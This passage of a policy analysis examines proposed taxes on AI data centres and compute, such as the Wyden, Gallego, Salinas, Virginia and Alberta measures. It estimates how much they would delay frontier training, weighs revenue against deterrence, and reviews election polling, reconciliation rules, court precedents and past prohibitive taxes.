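Other proposals tax electricity. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an excise on data centres' energy use under which "the bigger the data center, the more they pay", as Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. Representative Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, a U.S. House bill, specifies a rate of one cent per kilowatt-hour. Virginia's legislature has approved an electricity tax on data centres, which TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) calls the first of its kind in the United States. The same post notes that the state kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment. The new tax covers power that data centres generate themselves, even from wind or solar, according to Greenberg Traurig's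 *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption*.

Alberta, Canada, plans a 2% levy on computer hardware from 31 December 2026. According to Mondaq, companies can credit the levy against provincial income tax, so it has no net effect once a data centre is profitable enough. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for a token tax on consumers' use of AI and give 10% as an example.

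The table's annual revenue figures for Wyden, Gallego and Salinas are illustrative. They assume the tax covers $700 billion of new data centres, about what the Senate staff expect hyperscalers to spend in 2026. They also assume that yearly receipts equal 22% of construction cost, as in a model data centre from the research group Tax Foundation (2025), and that each gigawatt of capacity costs $38 billion.

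| Proposal | Rate and base | Main purpose | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden | Low single-digit percentage of data-centre receipts | Help for workers and communities | $4.6 billion a year at 3% |
| Gallego | 10% of data-centre receipts | New revenue and fewer tax breaks | $15 billion a year |
| Moreno | 100% of state and local incentives | Cancelling local subsidies | Little, if data centres stop taking incentives |
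| Warner | No immediate write-off for AI data centres | Ending a federal tax break | $29.9 billion over ten years |
| Warren | Energy use, rising with size | Relief from energy bills, sharing AI's gains | Depends on the rate |
| Salinas | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour above 1 megawatt of capacity | Conservation, housing, pollution clean-up, roads and energy loans | $1.6 billion a year |
| Virginia (approved) | Electricity that data centres use | Contribution to energy costs | Depends on electricity use |
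| Alberta | 2% of hardware in grid-connected data centres drawing 75 megawatts or more | Early revenue | Little from profitable data centres |
| Token tax | For example, 10% of consumers' bills for AI | Replacing lost taxes on wages | Depends on consumer spending |

### What they would do to training

A tax on gross receipts is slightly heavier than it looks. If an operator charges $100 and owes $10 of it, the tax is 11.1% of the remaining $90. The other conversions need more assumptions, all of them illustrative:

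- Servers make up two thirds of the price of compute.
- Moreno's tax cancels a local incentive worth 6% of the price of the servers.
- Losing the immediate write-off costs a company 3.5% of the server's price after income tax, as in the earlier example. A deductible tax of 4.4% would cost it the same.
- Alberta charges its levy once, and the data centre has no income tax to credit it against.
- A one-gigawatt data centre runs at full power all year and costs $8.5 billion a year, including a fifth of its up-front cost.

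The delays come from the earlier formula, with frontier compute growing fivefold a year and suppliers passing on the whole tax.

| Proposal | Equivalent tax on compute | Delay if ε = 0.5 | Delay if ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas | 1.0% | 1 day | 2 days |
| Alberta | 1.3% | 2 days | 3 days |
| Warner | 2.9% | 3 days | 7 days |
| Wyden, at 3% | 3.1% | 3 days | 7 days |
| Moreno | 4.0% | 4 days | 9 days |
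| Gallego | 11.1% | 12 days | 24 days |

Wyden and Gallego would also end immediate write-offs for data centres. If ε is 1, this raises the delay to about two weeks under Wyden's plan and one month under Gallego's. At that elasticity, a one-year delay requires a 400% tax, which is equivalent to a receipts tax of 80% of an operator's revenue. Even doubling the price of compute would require an electricity tax of about 97 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than nine times the data centre's total operating costs.

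These delays are probably overestimated, because most of the proposals tax all compute, and suppliers may absorb much of the tax while chips are scarce. If suppliers passed on only 17% of it, as in the earlier example, Gallego's 10% rate would delay training by about four days.

The proposals look much harsher when compared with a data-centre operator's profit. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, warns that even a low rate could end new data-centre development. He applies a 3% tax to the Tax Foundation's model data centre, which costs $1 billion and earns $33 million of pre-tax profit on $220 million of revenue. The tax takes $6.6 million, a fifth of the profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where other taxes already take 80% of the profit, it would take all that remains. Gallego's rate would take two thirds of the profit before any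 other tax.

Michel's figures assume that the operator cannot raise its prices. If it could charge 3.1% more, it would recover the whole 3% tax. A receipts tax could therefore hurt operators with thin margins while making very little difference to a frontier developer. Michel is right that the tax would discourage some construction, but as builders dropped out, prices would rise toward the level at which new data centres were worthwhile again.

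A smaller provision in Wyden's draft, the denial of the federal research credit, could affect developers more than his excise. The Cato Institute lists the credit among four tax provisions that the draft would deny to data centres. In the R&D studies, the credit was worth about 13% of eligible spending. If a developer received it on all its research compute, losing it would raise the price of that compute by about 15% and delay training by a month at ε = 1. The effect would be much smaller if the law denied the credit only to data-centre owners and let developers keep claiming it for compute they rent.

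A token tax leaves the price of training unchanged. Irwin and colleagues rate its risk to innovation as low and that of a tax on FLOP as high, which counts against the token tax if the purpose is to slow frontier development. A token tax might even lead developers to shift some chips from serving customers to research, because a developer that absorbed a 10% tax would keep about 9% less of what each taxed customer paid.

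### When is compute a good source of revenue?

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask how governments should raise money if AI replaces most human labour. They treat a tax on compute as a tax on capital, since chips are equipment that companies can make more of. They advise against taxing the normal return on capital in today's economy, because taxing the minimum return investors need discourages investment.

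Their advice hardly changes in what they call stage 1, when labour earns little but people still account for most consumption. They say governments should then rely on consumption taxes, including taxes on consumers' use of AI. A compute tax is "only a secondary option" if consumption taxes cannot raise enough revenue.

Compute taxes become much more important in stage 2, when AI systems own much of the capital and use a growing share of output for purposes of their own. Taxes on wages and human consumption would miss that output. Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme case in which an AI system owns all the capital and people live on the tax revenue. The government has to decide how much to take each year and how much to leave so that the capital can grow. In the simplest version, the best rate is:

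yearly tax on AI capital = 1 − β

β is the weight people give to consumption next year relative to this year. At a typical value of 0.96, the tax is 4%. A more general version is:

yearly tax on AI capital = 1 − β^σ × R^(σ − 1)

R is the factor by which AI capital would grow in a year without the tax, and σ measures how willing people are to postpone consumption. If R is 1.2 and σ is 0.5, the rate is about 11%. The rate is higher because people who expect to be much richer later want to spend more now.

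The government would collect either tax every year on the value of the capital, so the total burden on compute is larger than 4% or 11%. If a data centre loses value evenly over five years, it is worth 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of its original cost at the start of each year. A 4% tax then adds up to 12% of the up-front cost, or about 11% of the price of compute. An 11% tax adds up to about 30% of the price of compute. With full pass-through and ε = 1, the 4% tax would delay frontier training by about three weeks and the 11% tax by about two months.

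In the model itself, the tax has a more lasting effect, because the AI system can invest only what it keeps after tax. A 4% tax would lower yearly growth in capital from 20% to about 15% for as long as the tax lasted. Today's developers can raise money from outside investors, so a constant tax is less likely to slow them permanently.

Korinek and Lockwood explicitly leave aside taxes meant to change behaviour, including taxes that charge developers for existential risk. Their case against compute taxes in stage 1 therefore doesn't apply to a corrective tax, and their advice for the current economy includes taxing activities that harm others. They also suggest exempting AI development from a compute tax, but that is the activity a training tax is meant to slow.

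Their treatment of rents is more favourable to taxing compute today. A government can in principle tax rents at close to 100% without discouraging anyone, although rents are hard to separate from a fair reward for risk. To the extent that suppliers' profits from scarce chips are rents, a tax on all compute is a sound way to raise money because it discourages little activity, which is also why it does little to slow AI.

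### Do raising money and slowing AI conflict?

Gordon and Patel make a more general version of that point in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research organisation. They argue that the aims of raising money and slowing AI "pull in opposite directions". A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves less to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

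The elasticity formula gives a way to test this. If developers would spend B on compute without a tax, and suppliers pass on the full amount, revenue is:

revenue = B × τ × (1 + τ)^(−ε)

Raising the rate brings in more from each remaining dollar of compute but leaves fewer dollars to tax. When ε is greater than 1, revenue peaks at:

τ = 1 ÷ (ε − 1)

When ε is 1 or less, tax revenue keeps rising with the rate. The table assumes for illustration, as before, that frontier developers would spend $100 billion a year on research compute if there were no tax.

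| Tax rate | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $9 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| 50% | $41 billion | $33 billion | $22 billion | **$15 billion** |
| 100% | $71 billion | $50 billion | **$25 billion** | $13 billion |
| 400% | $179 billion | $80 billion | $16 billion | $3 billion |

Up to the revenue-maximising rate, a higher tax brings both more revenue and more delay. At ε = 2, that rate is 100% and delays training by ten months; at ε = 3, it is 50% and delays training by nine. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, the revenue-maximising rate delays training by more than seven months however high ε is. A legislature that began at 10% could therefore raise the rate a long way before it had to choose between revenue and delay.

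Gordon and Patel are closer to the truth about taxes that raise a lot of money. If ε is 0.2, the low end of the likely range for leading developers in the first year or two, a 100% tax would raise $87 billion a year and delay training by only a month. But a legislature could not raise the rate indefinitely, because some developers would run out of money or give up. At ε = 0.5, a 400% tax would more than double what developers spend, from $100 billion to $224 billion.

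The conflict is also much sharper when developers make all-or-nothing decisions. The developer in the earlier example, whose large run used $1.2 billion of taxed compute, switched to a run half that size at a tax rate of 83% and gave up on training at 583%.

| Tax rate | Developer's choice | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Large run | $0.96 billion |
| 90% | Small run | $0.54 billion |
| 500% | Small run | $3 billion |
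| 600% | No run | Nothing |

Revenue falls by almost half when the tax first changes the developer's plan. As the rate rises from 90% to 500%, revenue grows more than fivefold while the plan stays the same. A government that depended on the money would have good reason to stop raising the rate at 500%, even if it introduced the tax to prevent the training run.

Gordon and Patel also say that a compute tax's base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. So far, frontier developers have spent the savings on larger runs. If a 100% tax halved training spending, growth of 3.5-fold a year would return it to its old level in less than seven months. The base would shrink only if developers stopped wanting larger runs or moved the work somewhere the tax did not apply.

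They also worry that slower AI would slow growth and so reduce revenue from other taxes. They cite a working paper by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, in which AI lowers projected federal debt three decades from now by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP. If this saving builds up evenly and a five-month delay in training delays all of it by five months, the government would lose 0.5 to 0.7 points, or $160 billion to $200 billion at today's GDP. At ε = 1, a 100% tax would raise that much in three to four years. The loss would be larger if most of the saving came late in the period, but a tax that lasted a decade would probably still raise more than the government lost.

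## Could a rate high enough to deter be enacted and kept?

Congress will probably consider taxes on data centres in 2027, and some version could pass. A training tax high enough to deter developers would be much harder to enact. Its rate would have to be at least about ten times the highest rate now proposed, and developers would have to believe that the tax would outlast the next election.

### The November 2026 elections

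Democrats won both chambers of Congress. KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* reports that they will hold a 56–44 Senate majority from January and had gained 42 House seats with counting nearly over. President Trump vowed to veto their bills, according to CityNews' *Democrats win U.S. Senate, ending Republican dominance* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need votes from 11 Republican senators and roughly 30 Republican representatives.

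When voters decided directly on data centres, they nearly always chose to restrict them. The pollster Alex Lundry tracked 47 local measures on the 3 November ballot, and the side restricting data centres won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes (Lundry 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). Akin cites a wider count from Ballotpedia, in which voters favoured limits in 52 of 53 measures decided by mid-November. These were mostly small places, many of which already had a disputed project. But national exit polls by NBC and CBS both found 76% of voters opposed to a data centre in their community, including 62% of Republicans in the CBS poll.

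Republican senators Josh Hawley and Bernie Moreno want to take tax incentives away from data centres. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so 56 Democrats would need only four Republicans to join them. Akin thinks the most likely result is a narrow law that ends existing incentives. Mayer Brown doubts that even this would pass on its own, but says it could be added to one of several larger bills, including a renewal of highway spending that needs more than $100 billion in new revenue.

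The measures with the most Republican support are among those that would slow AI the least. Ending immediate write-offs would delay frontier training by about a week at most. Ted Lieu, the House Democrat who appears most likely to lead a proposed select committee on AI, says the United States must keep building data centres to compete with China.

### Are voters angry about AI or about electricity bills?

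Lundry argues that the election was about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of it people could see and vote against. In a national survey by TrueDot.ai, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, while 15% named harms from AI. Only 3% called data centres the most important issue in their vote. OpenAI paid for the survey, which is a reason for caution, although its most useful result is about how wording affected the answers. When TrueDot asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, 57% said "a lot" or "some". The share was 33% in the other half, who were first asked whether those positions had mattered at all.

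Bills play a smaller role in other surveys. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey in which 1,000 adults explained their views of local data centres in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of answers, distrust of AI and its industry in 13%, and utility costs in 10%. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* describes an experiment that compared attitudes to data centres, warehouses, landfills and nuclear power plants. People seemed to judge the other facilities on their pros and cons, but to treat the question about data centres as one about the AI industry.

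Support for slowing AI is also broad. An AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found that 64% of Americans, including about half of Republicans, think AI is developing too fast. Support weakens when slowing down means giving something up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that very few people want to stop AI completely, and that most want the United States to develop it faster than China does. Navigator Research tested two replies to an argument for building more data centres. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 44 points for a reply that promised to protect consumers and make technology companies pay their fair share, and by four points for one that promised to slow or stop construction.

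Companies could address much of the anger about electricity bills, the most common complaint against data centres, without training any less. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide moratoriums softens if AI companies commit to paying the related electricity costs. If companies had to pay an extra amount equal to the entire operating cost of their data centres, the one-gigawatt data centre in the earlier example would cost an extra $0.9 billion a year on top of $8.5 billion, or about 11%. That would delay frontier training by about three weeks.

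### What people say about taxing AI

Taxing AI companies is popular when the money goes to something people want. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found 74% support for a tax on AI companies to fund job training, and 59% for one to fund a universal basic income. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, respondents could choose any number of policies from a list, and 40% chose a tax on AI companies and data centres that would pay every American a dividend, compared with 18% who chose a ban on using AI.

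Voters may even accept very large taxes. Pearl (2026) reports 69% support for a plan like Senator Bernie Sanders's, a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares. At Anthropic's offering price, its shares would be worth $750 billion. But a one-time tax paid in shares does not raise the price of additional chip-hours, so a developer that paid it would have almost the same reasons to train as before.

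These polls found support for making AI companies pay, but none included a question about a tax that would double or quintuple the cost of training, raise less money the more training it deterred, and possibly leave China ahead. A legislature could use that support to justify a 10% tax, but it would need a different argument for a 400% tax.

### The case against a compute tax

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes even low rates. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that the tax would make AI more expensive for companies that use it and slow productivity growth, which official forecasts already put at only 1.4% a year. ITIF also expects developers to move abroad, and names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as countries that want them. In response to the worry that AI will shrink the tax base, ITIF calculates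 that labour's share of income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined.

ITIF's first two objections weaken each other. If AI development moved abroad and continued at the same pace, American companies could still buy the results, and most of the productivity would survive. The tax would cause a large productivity loss only if it slowed AI, which ITIF says it would not do.

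Reason Foundation accepts that governments tax cigarettes to discourage smoking, but says "computing is not a vice". This is a fair objection to a tax on all compute, but not to a tax on frontier training alone.

Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, adds that the tax base is too small. One optimistic forecast puts AI spending at $1.4 trillion next year, so even a 100% tax that changed nobody's behaviour would raise less than the federal deficit. The small base is a significant problem if the tax is meant to fund a basic income, but it hardly matters if the aim is to reduce the number of training runs. Michel's warning that development would move offshore applies in both cases.

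The blogger Bayesian Investor supports a temporary compute tax but concedes that it would be inefficient. He would use it only if sudden job losses threatened to cause a government debt crisis, and says economists who object are judging it as a tax for normal times, although its aim is to avoid ruin. He also thinks relocation would be slow, because data centres take years to move and some need to be near their users. Nearness to users matters little for training, which can happen far from any customer. But the years needed to move data centres would give a government time in which it could extend the tax to its developers' training abroad.

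Opponents and supporters agree on one provision, which concerns the research credit. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* calls the credit a subsidy that Congress should repeal for every company. For developers that claim the credit on all their research compute, repeal could matter more than any tax rate now proposed.

### Do AI executives want a tax?

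Several leaders of frontier companies now say they want to slow down. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

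None of Amodei's three steps is a tax. Faivre and Cen report that he and Altman have discussed taxing AI as a way to share its gains, with Amodei stressing redistribution if AI displaces workers and Altman proposing a fund that would distribute the returns from owning AI. No leading executive seems to have endorsed a tax meant to deter training. Evaluators cost a developer very little, whereas a 100% tax on research compute would cost Anthropic about $26 billion a year. Still, a uniform tax is one way for a company to slow down without falling behind, so executives who say they can't slow down because they would fall behind should at least have to explain why they would oppose it.

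### Passing a tax by simple majority

Unlike most AI regulation, a training tax could pass the Senate with a simple majority. The Senate can pass tax and spending bills through a procedure called budget reconciliation, which prevents a filibuster. A Democratic majority could therefore pass the tax in the Senate without Republican votes, though the president could still veto it.

The Byrd rule restricts what a reconciliation bill can include. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its other effects. The Senate parliamentarian advises whether the objection is valid, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

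At most rates, this probably wouldn't rule out a tax meant to change behaviour. On the earlier figures, with an elasticity of one, a 100% tax would raise $50 billion a year, which would be hard to call incidental. The problem arises at rates high enough to end training. In the earlier example of a single developer, a 500% tax raised $3 billion and a 600% tax raised nothing. If official forecasters expected the second result, the tax would have no revenue to justify its place in the bill. But developers respond slowly, so the forecast would probably show substantial revenue in the first few years even at a very high rate.

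The rule is a bigger problem for non-tax measures that accompany the tax. In 2025 Republicans tried to use reconciliation to remove silencers and short-barrelled rifles from a federal system of taxes and registration. The parliamentarian advised against ending the registration, so Republicans cut the $200 tax to zero and left the registration in place. Similarly, a training tax might stay in a bill while safety audits or a cap on the largest training run were removed. Enacting a firm cap together with a tax would therefore take 60 votes, or two separate laws.

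Neither route avoids the president's veto. Akin imagines a "build and tax" bargain, in which Trump accepts a tax on data centres while construction continues, and he has said that AI companies should "give something back to the public". Such a bargain suits a low rate, but supporters of a deterrent rate probably have to wait for a president who wants one, in January 2029 at the earliest.

### Would courts call it a tax or a penalty?

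The American Constitution lets Congress levy taxes, but the Supreme Court has sometimes ruled that a charge was really a punishment. In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), it struck down a charge of 10% of annual profits on companies that employed children. The charge did not depend on how many children a company employed, applied only if the company knew it was employing them, and was enforced partly by labour inspectors.

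In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court upheld as a tax the payment the Affordable Care Act required from people without health insurance. Tax officials collected it, nobody had to prove intent, and it could never exceed the price of insurance. The Court accepted that taxes may aim to influence behaviour, but did not say how heavy a tax must be to become a penalty.

A charge that rises with the amount of compute, applies whatever the developer intended and is paid to the tax authority looks much more like the second case. A large fee charged in full once a developer crosses a threshold would be riskier. The rate may matter less than it seems. In 1994 the Court struck down a Montana tax of more than eight times the market value of illegal drugs, because the state charged it only after an arrest, on drugs it had already destroyed. The Court also said that neither a high rate nor a deterrent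 purpose automatically made the tax a punishment.

Losing this argument would matter less to Congress now than it did in 1922. The Court then took a narrow view of Congress's power to regulate commerce between states, which is why reformers had turned to taxes. The Court now takes a much broader view, so Congress could probably defend a penalty on frontier training as a regulation of business.

### Taxes that Congress meant to be prohibitive

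Congress has several times set a tax mainly to stop something. The match and gun percentages in the table are rough, because prices varied.

| Tax | Rate | Compared with the value taxed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State bank notes, 1865 | 10% of face value when a bank paid them out | 10% | Notes in circulation fell from about $143 million in 1865 to $4 million in 1867 |
| White phosphorus matches, 1912 | 2 cents per hundred | About 200% of the retail price | Manufacture ended |
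| Machine guns, 1934 | $200 per sale | About 100% of the price of a Thompson submachine gun | Legal sales continued, and Congress banned new guns for civilians in 1986 |

The 10% tax on bank notes was the lowest of these rates but one of the most effective. A bank that issued its own notes earned interest on the money it lent out, perhaps 6% a year. The tax applied to the notes' face value, so it took more than a year of that income and was far above the break-even rate. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869), where the bank had complained that the tax was heavy enough to destroy the business.

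Banks also had alternatives. Many took national charters, which let them issue notes under federal rules, and those that remained under state law relied more on deposits and cheques. Match makers had an even easier alternative. White phosphorus poisoned the workers who handled it, but a safer compound cost only a little more, and the Diamond Match Company gave up its American patent on that compound before the law passed. People kept buying matches after the tax ended the use of white phosphorus.

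Frontier training has neither feature, since its expected profits may be several times its cost and a smaller model is a poor substitute for a developer that wants to lead. A training tax would therefore need a rate closer to that of the match tax, or higher, and would meet more resistance.

Inflation can erode a prohibitive tax if the legislature doesn't raise the rate. The machine-gun tax has been $200 since 1934. By 1986 that was worth less than $25 in 1934 money, and Congress turned to a ban. A charge fixed in dollars per FLOP would become more burdensome at first, but it would still lose its deterrent effect as developers' budgets grew and their models became more valuable.

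### How far carbon prices fall short

Carbon pricing is the closest modern test of whether governments will charge what economists recommend. The World Bank's 2025 review found that carbon taxes and permit systems covered about 28% of global emissions, at an average price of about $19 a tonne. The Environmental Protection Agency under President Biden estimated the harm from emissions at about $190 a tonne. The average price is therefore about a tenth of that estimate for the emissions covered, and about 3%, or $5 a tonne, across all emissions.

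Suppose the danger justified a 1,000% tax on training and legislatures fell short by the same proportions. If the elasticity is one, enacting a tenth of the justified rate (a 100% tax) would delay training by about five months, and enacting 3% of it (a tax of about 30%) would delay training by two months.

A training tax could be easier to enact and keep than the comparison with carbon taxes suggests, because it would reach a handful of companies rather than every driver. But those companies are rich and, unlike most drivers, can warn a government that it is about to lose a technological race. Carbon taxes have also been easiest to keep where they spared companies exposed to foreign competition. Sweden introduced its tax in 1991 and has since raised the general rate more than fivefold, but for most of that time it charged manufacturers much less. The same exemption would not work for a training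 tax, because every frontier developer faces foreign competition and would be exempt.

### Would developers believe it?

If a simple majority can pass a tax, a later one can repeal or postpone it. Australia began charging for carbon emissions in 2012 and repealed the charge two years later, after a change of government. Congress used reconciliation in 2022 to create a charge on methane from oil and gas, and used it again in 2025 to postpone the charge until 2034. A developer planning its next model would take the risk of such a reversal into account.

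Let q be the chance that the legislature repeals the tax within a year. A developer that would train either way gains by waiting if:

q × tax rate (τ) × cost of taxed compute > cost of a year's delay

If the tax has an even chance of repeal, delaying the run with $1.2 billion of taxed compute by a year saves the developer money on average at any tax rate above 83% if the delay costs it $500 million, or above 167% if the delay costs $1 billion. The leaders in a race lose the most by waiting, so expected repeal would mainly delay the developers that are behind.

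Waiting for repeal delays training, which may help a government that needs a year to prepare. It has no long-run benefit, because suppliers that expect the tax to last only two years will keep building factories and data centres. The postponed runs would then have plenty of chips available after repeal.

If developers expect the tax to rise, they will train sooner. Under the earlier schedule for halving the growth of compute, the tax is 124% after one year and 400% after two. For the $6 billion model, a run at the end of the first year makes a profit of about $2.5 billion, while the same run a year later loses $800 million, so the developer would pay a lot to train early. A legislature can shorten the rush by applying the tax from the day the bill is introduced, since the Supreme Court allowed a tax change to apply retroactively by slightly more than a year in *United States v. Carlton* (1994).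 But it can't backdate increases that are meant to be gradual.

Polls on dividends suggest that giving the revenue to voters might protect the tax, but it did not protect Canada's consumer fuel charge, which returned about 90% of the money to households. Many households did not realise that they were getting the money back. The rate was due to rise every year until it reached C$170 a tonne in 2030, but the government dropped the charge in 2025, when it was C$80.
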